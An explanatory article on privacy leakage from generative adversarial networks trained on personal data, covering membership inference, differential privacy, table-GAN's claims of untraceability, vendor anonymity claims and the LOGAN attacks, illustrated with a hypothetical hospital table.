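# Privacy leakage from generative adversarial networks trained on personal data

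## How a GAN learns from personal records and how leakage is measured

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that trains two neural networks against each other to produce new data resembling its training data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and tested it on small pictures of digits, faces and objects. Researchers have since applied it to medical and financial records. A GAN trained on a table of real people outputs a table of the same form, but its rows do not correspond one to one with real people. An organisation can share this table with people who are not allowed to see the original records. Some proponents hold that such output is anonymous. Privacy leakage is whatever an outsider can learn about a particular person, from the output or the model itself, only because that person's record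 was used in training.

Suppose a hospital has a table of 1,000 patients who all have the same disease. Each row gives one patient's age, sex, postcode, admission date, length of stay and medication. The hospital serves a district of 100,000 people, and it trains a GAN to produce a similar table that it can share with outside researchers.

### The two networks

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector z, into a synthetic row G(z). The discriminator, D, takes any row and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the row came from the hospital's table and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on a single quantity V, which D's updates push up and G's updates push down:

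$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real record, p_data is the distribution of real records, and p_z is the distribution of the latent vector, usually a bell curve. E is the average over random draws from the distribution in its subscript. The left-hand term is large when D scores real rows near 1, and the right-hand term is large when D scores synthetic rows near 0. Both terms are averages of logarithms of numbers below 1, so V is never above zero. If D scores every real row 0.9 and every synthetic row 0.1, V is about −0.21. If D cannot separate them and outputs 0.5 for everything, V falls to −log 4, about −1.39.

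Training alternates between the two networks. One step uses a batch of real rows and a batch of synthetic ones to adjust D's parameters so that V rises. The next draws fresh latent vectors and adjusts G's parameters so that V falls. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the best generator has a distribution equal to p_data.

That theorem concerns the distribution of all possible patients, but in practice the averages are taken over the hospital's 1,000 rows. If the table replaces p_data, the same proof shows that the ideal generator outputs the real rows, each equally often. Real training stops well short of this, partly because the networks have limited capacity and partly because nobody trains D to its optimum at each step (Goodfellow and colleagues warned that doing so on a finite dataset would cause overfitting). Still, the objective has no term that penalises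 copying.

### How real records reach the generator

The generator never takes in a real row. Goodfellow and colleagues counted this as a possible statistical advantage, since nothing copies parts of the data directly into the generator's parameters. What changes those parameters is a gradient that passes through the discriminator:

$$\nabla_{\theta_G} \log(1 - D(G(z))) = -\frac{1}{1 - D(G(z))} \cdot \left.\frac{\partial D(x)}{\partial x}\right|_{x = G(z)} \cdot \frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta_G}$$

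θ_G stands for the generator's parameters. The middle factor is the important one for privacy: it gives the direction in which a small change to the synthetic row would raise D's score. That direction depends on D's parameters, and the real rows shaped those.

Suppose one patient is 97 years old and stayed 200 days, far from anyone else in the table. Whenever that row appears in a batch, the update tends to raise D's output near it. A synthetic row that falls nearby then receives a gradient pointing towards the real one, and the generator's parameters shift to produce more rows like it. Nothing in this process limits how much of a single patient's record the generator can learn.

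Table generators used in practice draw on real data in further ways. The best-known example is CTGAN, a GAN that Xu and colleagues designed for tables in 2019. *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (Zuo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces where CTGAN uses real data. Before training, CTGAN fits a mixture of bell curves to each numerical column. During training, it uses the column frequencies to choose which kind of row to generate next, then looks up real rows to match. Because of this matching, rows with uncommon values enter training more often than their share of the table. This helps the model learn rare categories, but it also gives patients with uncommon values more influence on the model.

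GANs remain common in work on patient data. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare* (Castagno, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 clinical studies and found that GANs, including CTGAN, were the most frequent method. Only nine of the 37 used a formal privacy model or test, and 15 reported no privacy mechanism beyond basic access controls. For medical images, *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) counted GANs in 119 of 160 studies and diffusion models in 28, though the use of diffusion models has risen in recent years. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step. They have overtaken GANs on image quality, according to the survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), and are now overtaking them on tables too. When Zuo and colleagues compared generators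 on six financial datasets, the diffusion model TabDiff scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on how well each column's distribution matched the original, while CTGAN scored 0.77 to 0.93. The gap matters less for some uses, as classifiers trained on CTGAN's output did better on three of the six datasets.

### What the hospital can release

An attacker's options depend on which data and models leave the hospital. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four levels of access, which the table below applies to the hospital.

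| The hospital releases | The attacker can |
| --- | --- |
| A synthetic table | Measure how close a target's record lies to the synthetic rows, or train an imitation GAN on them |
| A service that turns a latent vector of the user's choice into a row | Try many latent vectors and keep the one whose output comes closest to the target |
| The generator, with its parameters | Run the same search much faster by following gradients, and generate unlimited rows |
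| The generator and the discriminator | Feed the target's record to the discriminator and read off the score |

Security researchers call access to only a model's outputs black-box and access to its parameters white-box. Researchers commonly publish the generator, but developers normally discard the discriminator after training. Chen and colleagues regard the discriminator's release as rare. It happens when a team publishes the whole model so that others can continue training it.

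A classifier returns a confidence score for any record it is given, and an attacker can inspect that score for signs that the record was in the training data. A GAN's generator returns no such score, so an attacker without access to the discriminator has to construct one, for instance from the distance between the target's record and the nearest synthetic record.

### Membership, attributes and memorisation

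Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the adversary a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The adversary, who has access to the model, guesses which it was given.

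An attacker who already holds a patient's record can still learn something sensitive by finding out whether it was in the hospital's table. Everyone in the table has the disease, so a correct "yes" amounts to a diagnosis. An employer, for example, might know an employee's age, postcode, dates of absence and length of stay but not the reason for the stay. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) made this point about clinical records, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) cites a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that treats such an inference as a violation of confidentiality. If a table covered a country's whole population, membership would reveal almost nothing by itself, though a successful attack would still show that the model depends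 on individual records.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows some of a person's attributes and uses the release to guess a missing one. The attacker might search the synthetic table for rows with the neighbour's age, sex and postcode and take their most common medication. Shokri and colleagues insist on separating two possible explanations for a correct guess. The model may have learned a real pattern, such as a drug that doctors prescribe to nearly all older patients with the disease, or it may have retained the neighbour's own row. Any useful model learns real patterns, and they would expose the neighbour even if the neighbour's record had not been in the training data. A fair test therefore compares the attacker's success on people in the training set with success on similar people outside it.

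Retaining the row is a case of memorisation, in which a model depends on individual training records beyond what the population's patterns explain, sometimes to the point of reproducing them. Overfitting is a related but coarser idea. A model overfits when it performs better on its training records than on new records from the same population. Because this is an average over the whole dataset, a model can show little overfitting and still have memorised a few unusual records. Shokri and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often on overfitted models, but the relationship was loose enough for them to conclude that the model's structure matters too.

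An attacker can learn to detect whether a record was in a model's training set by practicing on shadow models, which imitate the target model but are trained on records the attacker chose. Shokri and colleagues trained another model on the shadow models' outputs to distinguish members of the training set from non-members, then applied it to the target. Against classifiers that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% and 74% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. On Texas hospital discharge records, it exceeded 70%.

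The method can also be applied to generators, with mixed results. Zuo and colleagues took one training record, gave it a false label, and trained ten pairs of shadow generators, with the record included in the training data for only one generator in each pair. A classifier then tried to tell from a synthetic table whether its generator had been trained with the record. Its success rate stayed close to 0.5 for nearly every generator and dataset, including the generators without any privacy protection. Zuo and colleagues do not take this as evidence of safety. Their classifier usually gave the same answer for every table, which suggests that the attack failed to find a usable signal, but a better attack might still find one.

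### Scoring an attack

Most attacks give each record a score and classify those above some threshold as members of the training set. The true-positive rate is the share of members classified as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members classified as members. A stricter threshold lowers both. The usual summary over all thresholds is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every member scores higher than every non-member.

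Carlini and colleagues argue that this average hides what matters. They compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on the rest, and the second is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. The second is practically useless, but the first could seriously harm the people it identifies, even though its AUC is barely above 0.5. An attack can also have a higher average accuracy and still be poor at identifying members. A simple attack on an image classifier reached 60% accuracy, but it was right only 48% of the time about the 1% of images it most confidently marked as members. Its accuracy came from recognising images that had *not* been in the training set.

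A recommended measure of leakage is the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The hospital example shows why. Suppose an attacker tests all 100,000 people in the district, correctly flags 5% of the 1,000 whose records are in the table, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,000 whose records are not. That makes 50 correct accusations and 99 false ones. A flagged person therefore has a 34% chance (50 of 149) of being in the table, up from 1% before the attack.

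Small changes in the false-positive rate greatly affect this result. At 1% instead of 0.1%, the attacker would flag 990 outsiders, and fewer than 5% of the accusations would be correct. Prior knowledge matters as much. An attacker who has narrowed the field to 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders would, at the original rates, make about 51 accusations, 50 of them correct. The AUC would indicate little of this, because it is only about 0.52 if the attack ranks everyone else at random.

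The same paper introduced LiRA, a stronger attack designed for low false-positive rates. The attacker trains shadow models with and without the target's record, measures how well each group fits that record, and checks which group the real model resembles more. At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified about ten times as many members as earlier attacks did, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says it is still widely regarded as the state of the art at those rates. Carlini and colleagues built it for classifiers, so applying it to a GAN requires a substitute for the classifier's score.

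### Differential privacy

Attacks can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack proves nothing about the next one. Differential privacy is a guarantee that covers all attacks at once. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that takes a table and outputs a result, here a trained generator or a synthetic table. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two tables T and T′ that differ by one record and every set S of possible results,

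$$\Pr[M(T) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(T') \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor set by epsilon, apart from a small allowance for failure called delta. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a result that has a 1% probability without a patient's row has a probability of at most about 2.7% with it. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000. Delta has to be far below one divided by the number of records, because a hospital that published one random patient's full row out of 1,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 0.001.

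*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) gives a bound on membership inference, from which it follows that an attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives can catch at most 0.27% of members, or fewer than three of the hospital's 1,000. The attack in the worked example catches 5%, which would be possible only if ε were at least 3.9. This comparison assumes that the outsiders resemble the members, because the guarantee compares training with a person's row to training without it. At ε = 10 and the same false-positive rate, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the attack. Zuo and colleagues, who added differential privacy to CTGAN, used ε values of 1, 5 and 10 for high, medium and low protection.

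The guarantee survives any later processing, so if the discriminator's updates satisfy it and no other step uses the real rows, the generator and every synthetic table it produces also satisfy it, whatever else an attacker knows. It limits only what an attacker can learn because a person's own record was included. For example, if the hospital's synthetic table shows that nearly all patients over 80 with the disease take a certain blood thinner, anyone who knows that an 85-year-old neighbour has the disease can guess the neighbour's medication, even if the neighbour was never a patient there.

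## Table-GAN and the claim that synthetic records cannot be traced back

Park, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018), in *Data Synthesis based on Generative Adversarial Networks*, designed table-GAN to produce synthetic tables that a company could share with its partners without worrying about leaks. The partners would train machine-learning models on the synthetic table and get about the same results as from the original. Park and colleagues also argued that nobody could trace a synthetic row back to a person, and companies that sell synthetic data have since repeated their argument.

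### How table-GAN works

Table-GAN rearranges each row into a small square grid of numbers, padded with zeros where necessary, and processes the grid with convolutional networks, which are best known from image processing. Besides the generator and the discriminator, it has a classifier, a third network trained on the real table to predict one column from the others. In the hospital's table, that column might be the medication. The generator's loss goes up whenever the classifier's prediction for a synthetic row differs from the value in that row. Park and colleagues added the classifier to prevent contradictory rows, such as a male patient with uterine cancer.

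They also added an "information loss", which compares the two tables as a whole. Just before the discriminator computes its score for a row, it has turned the row into a long list of numbers, f. Table-GAN averages these lists over the real rows and over the synthetic rows, and measures the distance between the two averages:

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \left\| \mathbb{E}[f_x] - \mathbb{E}[f_{G(z)}] \right\|_2$$

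It does the same with standard deviations to get L_sd. The generator's information loss is then

$$L_{\text{info}} = \max(0,\ L_{\text{mean}} - \delta_{\text{mean}}) + \max(0,\ L_{\text{sd}} - \delta_{\text{sd}})$$

The two thresholds control privacy in table-GAN and are unrelated to the delta of differential privacy. When both are zero, training penalizes the generator for any gap between the averages. When both are 0.2, which Park and colleagues call the high-privacy setting, it does not penalize gaps of up to 0.2, and the synthetic table resembles the original less.

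The thresholds apply only to averages and spreads over the whole table. The ordinary GAN loss applies at every setting, and its gradient can still draw synthetic rows towards an unusual patient's row.

### The missing link

Park and colleagues argue that "re-identification attacks are impossible" because there is no one-to-one relationship between real and synthetic records. They reason in a footnote that anonymisation modifies the original rows one by one, so each published row still corresponds to one person, and that this correspondence is the main reason re-identification works.

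The Table-GAN paper gives the example of a table listing six patients' postcodes, ages, salaries and diseases. A standard method, k-anonymity, blurs postcodes and ages until each person shares them with at least k − 1 others. After the blurring, three patients aged 40 or under all have the postcode 4767*. Their diseases are AIDS, Ebola and cancer, and the table still shows their real salaries of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. Anyone who knows that a 29-year-old neighbour is in the table can narrow the neighbour's disease to these three, and anyone who also knows the neighbour's salary can tell which one it is.

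Table-GAN blocks this attack. It generates the postcode, age, salary and disease in each synthetic row together, rather than attaching a blurred postcode to a real person's salary and disease, so the table contains no row belonging to the neighbour. Park and colleagues measured the distance from each real record to the nearest record in the released table, using only the sensitive columns. For ARX, a widely used anonymisation program, the distance was exactly zero on all four datasets because it had left those columns unchanged. Table-GAN's average distances ranged from 0.45 to 2.4 even at its least private setting. These are averages, so an individual patient's record could still be very close to a synthetic row.

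### The membership test

Park and colleagues wrote that preventing re-identification is useless if an attacker can accurately work out who was in the training data. They adapted Shokri and colleagues' shadow-model attack to test whether an attacker could.

Park and colleagues assume an attacker who knows table-GAN's design and can draw unlimited synthetic tables but has no access to the real discriminator. The attacker trains imitation table-GANs on the synthetic tables, runs records through the imitation discriminators, and trains a classifier to predict from the scores whether a record was in an imitation's training data. The researchers then tested the classifier on real records, half of which were in the original training table.

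The attack's scores were no higher than 0.64 at the least private setting, and raising the thresholds generally lowered them. On Los Angeles payroll records, the AUC fell from 0.60 at the middle setting to 0.46 at the most private one, which is no better than guessing.

The result that Park and colleagues single out is weaker evidence. On Adult, a dataset of 32,561 personal records, the attack's F-1 score fell from 0.51 at the least private setting to 0.19 at the most private. F-1 combines the share of "member" guesses that are correct with the share of members that the attack finds. But between the middle and most private settings, F-1 fell from 0.41 to 0.19 while the AUC was 0.5, no better than chance, at both. Random guessing in this test gives an F-1 of 0.41 if it labels 35% of people as members and 0.19 if it labels 12%. So at least that part of the fall could be due only to the classifier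 answering "member" less often.

Park and colleagues also weakened the attack by training its classifier with synthetic rows as the members and real rows as the non-members. The classifier could therefore do well in training by learning to tell synthetic rows from real ones. That didn't help in the test, where every record was real, so a better attack might have found more leakage.

### What vendors promise

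MOSTLY AI, a company that sells synthetic-data software, defines its product as data with "absolute, irreversible anonymization" that is "impossible to re-identify". In its glossary entry *One-to-one relationship*, the company argues, as Park and colleagues do in their footnote, that traditional anonymisation risks re-identification because it keeps a link between each record and one real person, and that synthetic data has no such link. Elsewhere it concludes that synthetic data is "private-by-design".

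The consulting firm Deloitte's *Privacy, Part 2* (2024) calls data synthesis "irreversible" because, unlike pseudonymisation, it leaves no key with which anyone could recover the original identities. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quoted in Ganev and De Cristofaro's *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), similarly claimed that synthesis makes any attack "virtually impossible" because it reduces the original data to a limited set of parameters and the individual observations "are simply no longer there".

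Some of these organisations qualify the claim in the same document. MOSTLY AI says that synthetic data without added privacy mechanisms does *not* protect privacy, and recommends preventing overfitting and removing extremely rare values before training. Deloitte warns that deep-learning models may memorise their training data, and reports that one model in its own experiments "essentially re-created the original dataset". These warnings are hard to reconcile with the argument that synthetic data is safe because nothing links it to the real records. Even when a model memorises its training data, there is no key or row-by-row correspondence, so if their absence were enough to protect privacy, the extra measures would be unnecessary.

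Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, compared what seven vendors say publicly about privacy. The table below combines their summary with the quotations they collected from the vendors' websites, which may have changed since.

| Vendor | Differential privacy | Evidence offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tonic.ai | Available, off by default | No outside audit |
| Hazy (SAS) | Mentioned only | Its own risk scores |
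| YData | Adjustable | Its own tests |
| Gretel | Optional | Its own privacy scores |
| Syntho | None | Review by experts from SAS, a software company |
| MOSTLY AI | Unclear | Two security certificates |
| DataCebo | Yes, with a stated epsilon | A bundled tool that measures it |

The entry for MOSTLY AI is unclear because Zhao and colleagues list differential privacy as optional in their summary and absent in their appendix. They also label Syntho "audited", but the review they quote assessed usefulness, specifically how well models trained on Syntho's data perform. MOSTLY AI's certificates cover general data handling and involve no test of the synthetic tables. Zhao and colleagues judge that only DataCebo offers a guarantee that customers can quantify.

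Zhao and colleagues also searched the text of about 18,200 papers from three large machine-learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ACL) in 2024 and 2025. Among papers with phrases such as "synthetic dataset" or "LLM-generated data", they looked for privacy language, such as "GDPR" or "safe to share", and for signs of verification, such as "differential privacy" or "membership inference". They report that a substantial fraction of the papers that use synthetic data mention privacy without any verification. At ICML 2025, only a small minority combined privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack.

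Keyword searches of this kind make mistakes in both directions. They count the word "confidential" in a routine ethics statement as a privacy claim, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the near-universal privacy language at NeurIPS to mandatory statements. They also count the word "epsilon" as a formal privacy mechanism, though it appears in many papers unrelated to privacy. The search terms are skewed towards text from language models, so the survey provides little evidence about GANs in particular. It is decent evidence that the habit is common, but not a reliable measure of how common it is.

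The best defence of the habit is that synthetic data reduces exposure in practice. A software tester who works with synthetic patients does not need to open the real table, even if a determined attacker might extract information from the synthetic one. Zhao and colleagues accept this, and object only when people treat reduced exposure as proof of privacy. They ask anyone who claims privacy to name the attack they have in mind and the risks left uncovered, and to give at least one piece of evidence.

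### "The generator never sees real data"

One privacy argument applies to GANs but not to diffusion models or most other generators. Iain Brown, the head of data science at SAS Northern Europe, said in AI Magazine (2025) that the generative model "never, ever sees real data". This is correct as a description of the architecture, because only the discriminator receives real data.

Bousquet, Livni and Moran (2019) built a mathematical model of this idea in *Passing Tests without Memorizing*. A generator proposes a distribution, a discriminator returns a test that separates it from the real data, and the two repeat this until no available test succeeds. Bousquet et al. agree that the discriminator "masks" the training data and that this may make copying less likely. But they write that information could still "leak" through the discriminator's feedback, and they leave open whether, and in what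 sense, the masking guarantees anything against memorisation.

Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one item among a million that the guesser has never seen. The discriminator's gradients give a GAN's generator much richer feedback than that. In table-GAN, the generator also gets corrections from a classifier trained on real rows and a measure of the gap between real and synthetic averages.

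Nor does passing the discriminator's tests rule out copying. Bousquet and colleagues treat the generator's goal as making the following quantity small:

$$\text{IPM}_{\mathcal{D}}(p, q) = \sup_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \left| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[d(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[d(x)] \right|$$

Here p is the real distribution, q is the generator's, and 𝒟 is the set of tests that the discriminator can use. The quantity is the largest difference between a test's average result on real data and its average result on synthetic data, over all tests in 𝒟. Their example is a machine that should compose new jazz, with every music expert on Earth as a possible test. A machine that only replays random tunes from its training collection does very well, although none of its tunes is new. They estimate that about 2,100 tunes are enough, with high probability, to keep every expert's approval rate within 0.1 of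 the rate for real jazz, even with seven billion experts.

*G-PATE* (2019) is a method for training a GAN with differential privacy. Its discriminators train on real records without any protection, but a private procedure filters everything that passes from them to the generator. This is enough to protect a generator released without the discriminators, because everything it learns about the real records comes through the filter.

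### What "irreversible" can mean

Calling a GAN "irreversible" can mean at least three things. It can mean that nobody can recover the latent vector from a synthetic record, the training table from the trained generator, or a real person's row from a synthetic row. All three may be true of the same GAN, but they don't make it private, as a simple example for each shows.

**From a synthetic record to its latent vector.** Many latent vectors can lead to the same row, especially once the software has rounded ages to whole years and picked medications from a fixed list, so there may be no way to tell which vector produced a given row. Now suppose that the hospital's generator has simply stored all 1,000 patients and uses the latent vector to pick one at random. Infinitely many vectors lead to each patient, so exact inversion is impossible. Yet every row it returns is a real patient's. The probability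 that a given patient appears at least once in n draws is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{n}$$

which is 63% for 1,000 draws and 99% for 5,000.

This generator also lacks the one-to-one relationship that Park and colleagues blamed for re-identification. In a synthetic table of 1,000 rows, about 368 patients would be missing, 368 would appear once and 264 would appear more than once. An attacker who looks up the 97-year-old with the 200-day stay would find the real row more often than not. Rules about the form of the output don't help much here. *Synthetic Tabular Data* points out that copying each true record k times satisfies a rule that every row must occur at least k times.

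An attacker doesn't need an exact inverse. Chen and colleagues search for a latent vector whose output comes close to a known record, and this works even when many vectors would do equally well.

Many different training tables could lead to the same generator parameters, so in general nobody can recover the whole table with certainty. Similarly, if a company publishes that it pays its ten employees 600,000 a year altogether, nobody can work out all ten salaries from that total alone. But an employee who knows that nine of the salaries add up to 510,000 can work out that the tenth is 90,000. If the company publishes the total again after someone leaves, even a stranger can work out the leaver's salary by subtraction, provided the others' pay hasn't changed.

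An attacker usually wants one fact about one person, and often knows a lot already. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite attacks on synthetic data that combine leakage about individuals with overly accurate aggregate statistics to predict people's unknown attributes, with a probability of up to 95% in some cases.

The Joint Research Centre's argument that synthesis reduces the data to a limited set of parameters also depends on how small that set is. The hospital's table has 1,000 rows and six columns, or 6,000 values. In a neural network, two neighbouring layers of 256 units have 65,536 connections between them, each with its own parameter. A generator of that size has plenty of parameters to store the table, though this doesn't prove that it has done so.

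A typical synthetic row from a well-trained GAN has no single patient as its source, so it cannot be traced back to a real row. Hash functions show how information can leak even when an output cannot be reversed. A hash function turns any input into a string of characters from which nobody has a practical way to compute the input. Suppose a clinic publishes the hashes of its patients' mobile numbers. British mobile numbers start with 07 and have nine further digits, which makes a billion possibilities. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second can try them all in under 17 minutes and see which ones match. Someone who already has a neighbour's number needs to calculate only one hash to learn whether the neighbour is a patient.

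The attacker in this example starts with a person and checks a guess about them against the release, as in membership inference. The attack does not depend on whether anyone could trace a synthetic row back to that person.

### An invertible generator that protects people

The opposite case is possible too. Suppose the hospital wants to publish synthetic lengths of stay and nothing else. It caps the very long stays, calculates the average and the spread, and adds enough random noise to both to satisfy differential privacy. The results are 9 days and 4 days, and the hospital publishes the generator

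$$G(z) = 9 + 4z$$

with z drawn from a bell curve. Anyone can invert this exactly. A synthetic stay of 14.2 days came from z = 1.3. But 1.3 is just a number that the hospital's computer drew at random, and no patient had any influence on it. Everything that the patients did influence is in the 9 and the 4, which the added noise protects.

Under differential privacy, even an exact copy of a real record does less harm. Bousquet and colleagues explain why with a story about two painters. Lisa learned to paint from Mona's pictures, and Mona accuses her of copying one of them. Lisa can't deny having seen it, so her best defence is that she might well have painted the same picture without seeing it. Differential privacy gives every patient a similar defence. If epsilon is small, a synthetic row that matches a patient's record could have appeared almost as easily without that record. Ganev and De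 Cristofaro consider this deniability particularly valuable for very sensitive data, and give the example of a synthetic dataset on human trafficking victims and perpetrators that the UN's International Organization for Migration released with differential privacy.

In *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues note that experiments suggest extra protection when the model stays hidden and only its output is public, though a rigorous theory is lacking. For linear regression, a very simple model, they found no such protection against an attacker who controls the seed, meaning the random input. Hiding the model or the latent vector is at best a supplement to the guarantee.

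The differential privacy guarantee also has to cover every step that uses the real data. AI Magazine describes an audit in which two graduate students took one night to find real customer names in a synthetic financial dataset made using differential privacy with supposedly conservative settings. With a small epsilon, a rare name should almost never appear in the output. Either the names were common enough to appear by chance, or the guarantee did not cover some step that used them.

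The privacy of a release depends on how much it changes when one person's record changes, and differential privacy lets us compare these examples on that basis. If the generator replays stored patients, 1,000 draws have a 63% chance of including the 97-year-old's row at least once when it is in the table, and no chance when it isn't. No epsilon can scale a probability of zero up to 63%, so this generator meets the definition only if delta is at least 0.63, which is no protection at all. The salary total and the list of hashes are worse because one person's entry is certain to change them, which requires a delta of 1. For the length-of-stay generator, the hospital can choose an epsilon of 1 and a tiny delta, and the guarantee then covers every patient, including the 97-year-old.

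## LOGAN: using a discriminator to recognise training records

A membership attack can use the scores from a GAN's discriminator, because an overfitted discriminator scores the real rows it was trained on higher than equally real rows it was not trained on. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017; published in a privacy journal in 2019) used this to build the first membership inference attacks on generative models.

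### Scoring candidates with the target's discriminator

In the white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the discriminator and a set of candidate records, and knows that n of them were in the training set. The attacker runs every candidate through the discriminator, sorts them by score and names the top n as members. The attacker doesn't need to train a model. With the hospital's discriminator, an attacker would score all 100,000 people in the district and name the 1,000 with the highest scores.

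Hayes and colleagues report accuracy as the share of these n guesses that are correct. Because the attacker names as many people as there are members, this is also the true-positive rate. Random guessing would score the share of candidates who are members, which was 10% to 20% in these experiments, not 50%.

The LOGAN experiments used 13,233 photographs of faces from the web, 60,000 small pictures of objects from the standard CIFAR-10 set, and 88,702 retina scans. For the face and object sets, the models trained on a random tenth of each. A second face experiment trained them on photographs of the ten people who had the most. The main target was DCGAN, a GAN built from convolutional networks. The others were BEGAN, whose discriminator learns to compress and rebuild images, and a hybrid of DCGAN with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that also learns to compress and rebuild images.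 The table gives the results for DCGAN and BEGAN, including those of the black-box attack described below.

| Training images | Guessing | White-box, DCGAN | White-box, BEGAN | Black-box, DCGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces of the ten most-pictured people | 12% | 98% | 60% | 63% |
| Random tenth of the faces | 10% | 100% | 62% | 40% |
| Random tenth of the objects | 10% | 100% | 19% | 37% |
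| Retina scans with moderate to severe disease | 20% | 95% | not tested | 22% |

The attack became more accurate as training went on. For the ten most-pictured people, it was 80% accurate after 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and 98% after 400. The hybrid model leaked almost nothing about the objects for about 250 epochs, then overfitted, and the attack reached 80% accuracy by epoch 400. BEGAN was much less vulnerable, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to better generalisation.

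### Attacking with samples alone

The black-box attack needs only the target's output. The attacker trains a new GAN on the target's synthetic images, then uses the new GAN's discriminator as in the white-box attack. If the target produces too many images close to its training images, the new discriminator should learn to give high scores in those regions. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's design. On faces, a DCGAN attacker did as well against the hybrid as against another DCGAN, but on objects it reached only 20% against the hybrid.

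On the random tenth of the faces, 40% accuracy means that the attacker correctly identified about 529 of the 1,323 members and wrongly labelled 794 of the 11,910 other images as members. This true-positive rate of 40%, at a false-positive rate of 6.7%, is about six times better than guessing, though most of the images labelled as members were not. The attack used 1.6 million synthetic images and took about 42 minutes. A hospital that publishes a single table of 1,000 rows gives an attacker far less data.

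Hayes and colleagues also tried simpler methods, with little success. Ranking the real images by their average Euclidean distance to the synthetic ones did no better than guessing, perhaps because an average over thousands of samples mostly reflects how typical an image is and hardly changes if one sample is very close to it. A version of Shokri and colleagues' shadow-model method, which required a tenth of the training set, reached about 18%.

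Attackers who already knew 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members scored higher, with 60% on the faces and 58% on the objects. If these scores include the members the attackers already knew, most of the gain is automatic, since 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70% is 58%.

### The retina scans

Hayes and colleagues included the retina scans because synthetic medical images are a likely use of GANs. They trained the target on the 19.7% of scans that showed moderate to severe diabetic retinopathy. The white-box attack reached 95% accuracy, and the black-box attack reached 22%, barely better than guessing. When the attacker knew 30% of the members and non-members, the black-box attack reached 81%.

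The guessing rate of 20% implies that the non-members were all the other scans, which showed mild disease or none. An attacker could therefore do well by recognising the disease. An attacker with labelled examples from both groups is effectively training a diagnostic tool, and Hayes and colleagues mention that software had already detected this disease with high accuracy. The 81% may therefore be weak evidence that the GAN remembered particular patients. A fair test would have compared the training scans with scans of other patients who were just as ill.

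The experiment with the ten most-pictured people has a similar weakness, because the non-members were mostly photographs of other people. The two experiments that used a random tenth of the data are better evidence, because members and non-members came from the same population. In those, the black-box attack still reached about four times the rate expected from random guessing.

### What the white-box result measures

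An attacker needs the discriminator to get the perfect scores in the table, and Chen and colleagues object that LOGAN did not consider the realistic situation in which only the generator is released. Hayes and colleagues had in mind an attacker who gets the discriminator through a data breach, or from a model that a company compresses and installs on phones. Both are possible, but a hospital can avoid most of the risk by deleting the discriminator after training.

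A discriminator can also hold information about training records that doesn't appear in the synthetic data. In a comparison of attacks in *Reconstruction and Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019), *LOGAN*'s white-box attack performed best on a dataset where the generated images were very poor. Attacks that compared records with the output did better where the images were good, since they depend on the generator reproducing features of its training data. In *Mace*, Xu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) call the discriminator's score the most successful known signal for attacking GANs, but on images of skin lesions they measured a much smaller risk when the attacker had only synthetic data.

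The other main objection is overfitting, because the target models were trained on only 1,323 face images or 6,000 object images, for up to 400 epochs. Hayes and colleagues reply that GANs need hundreds of epochs to produce good images, and that the developers of DCGAN and BEGAN used 2 and 1.5 times as many updates, after adjusting for training set size. The white-box attack also stayed near 100% on larger training sets. The black-box attack's advantage shrank as the training set grew, and almost vanished when 90% of the candidates were members, partly because guessing already scores 90% in that case.

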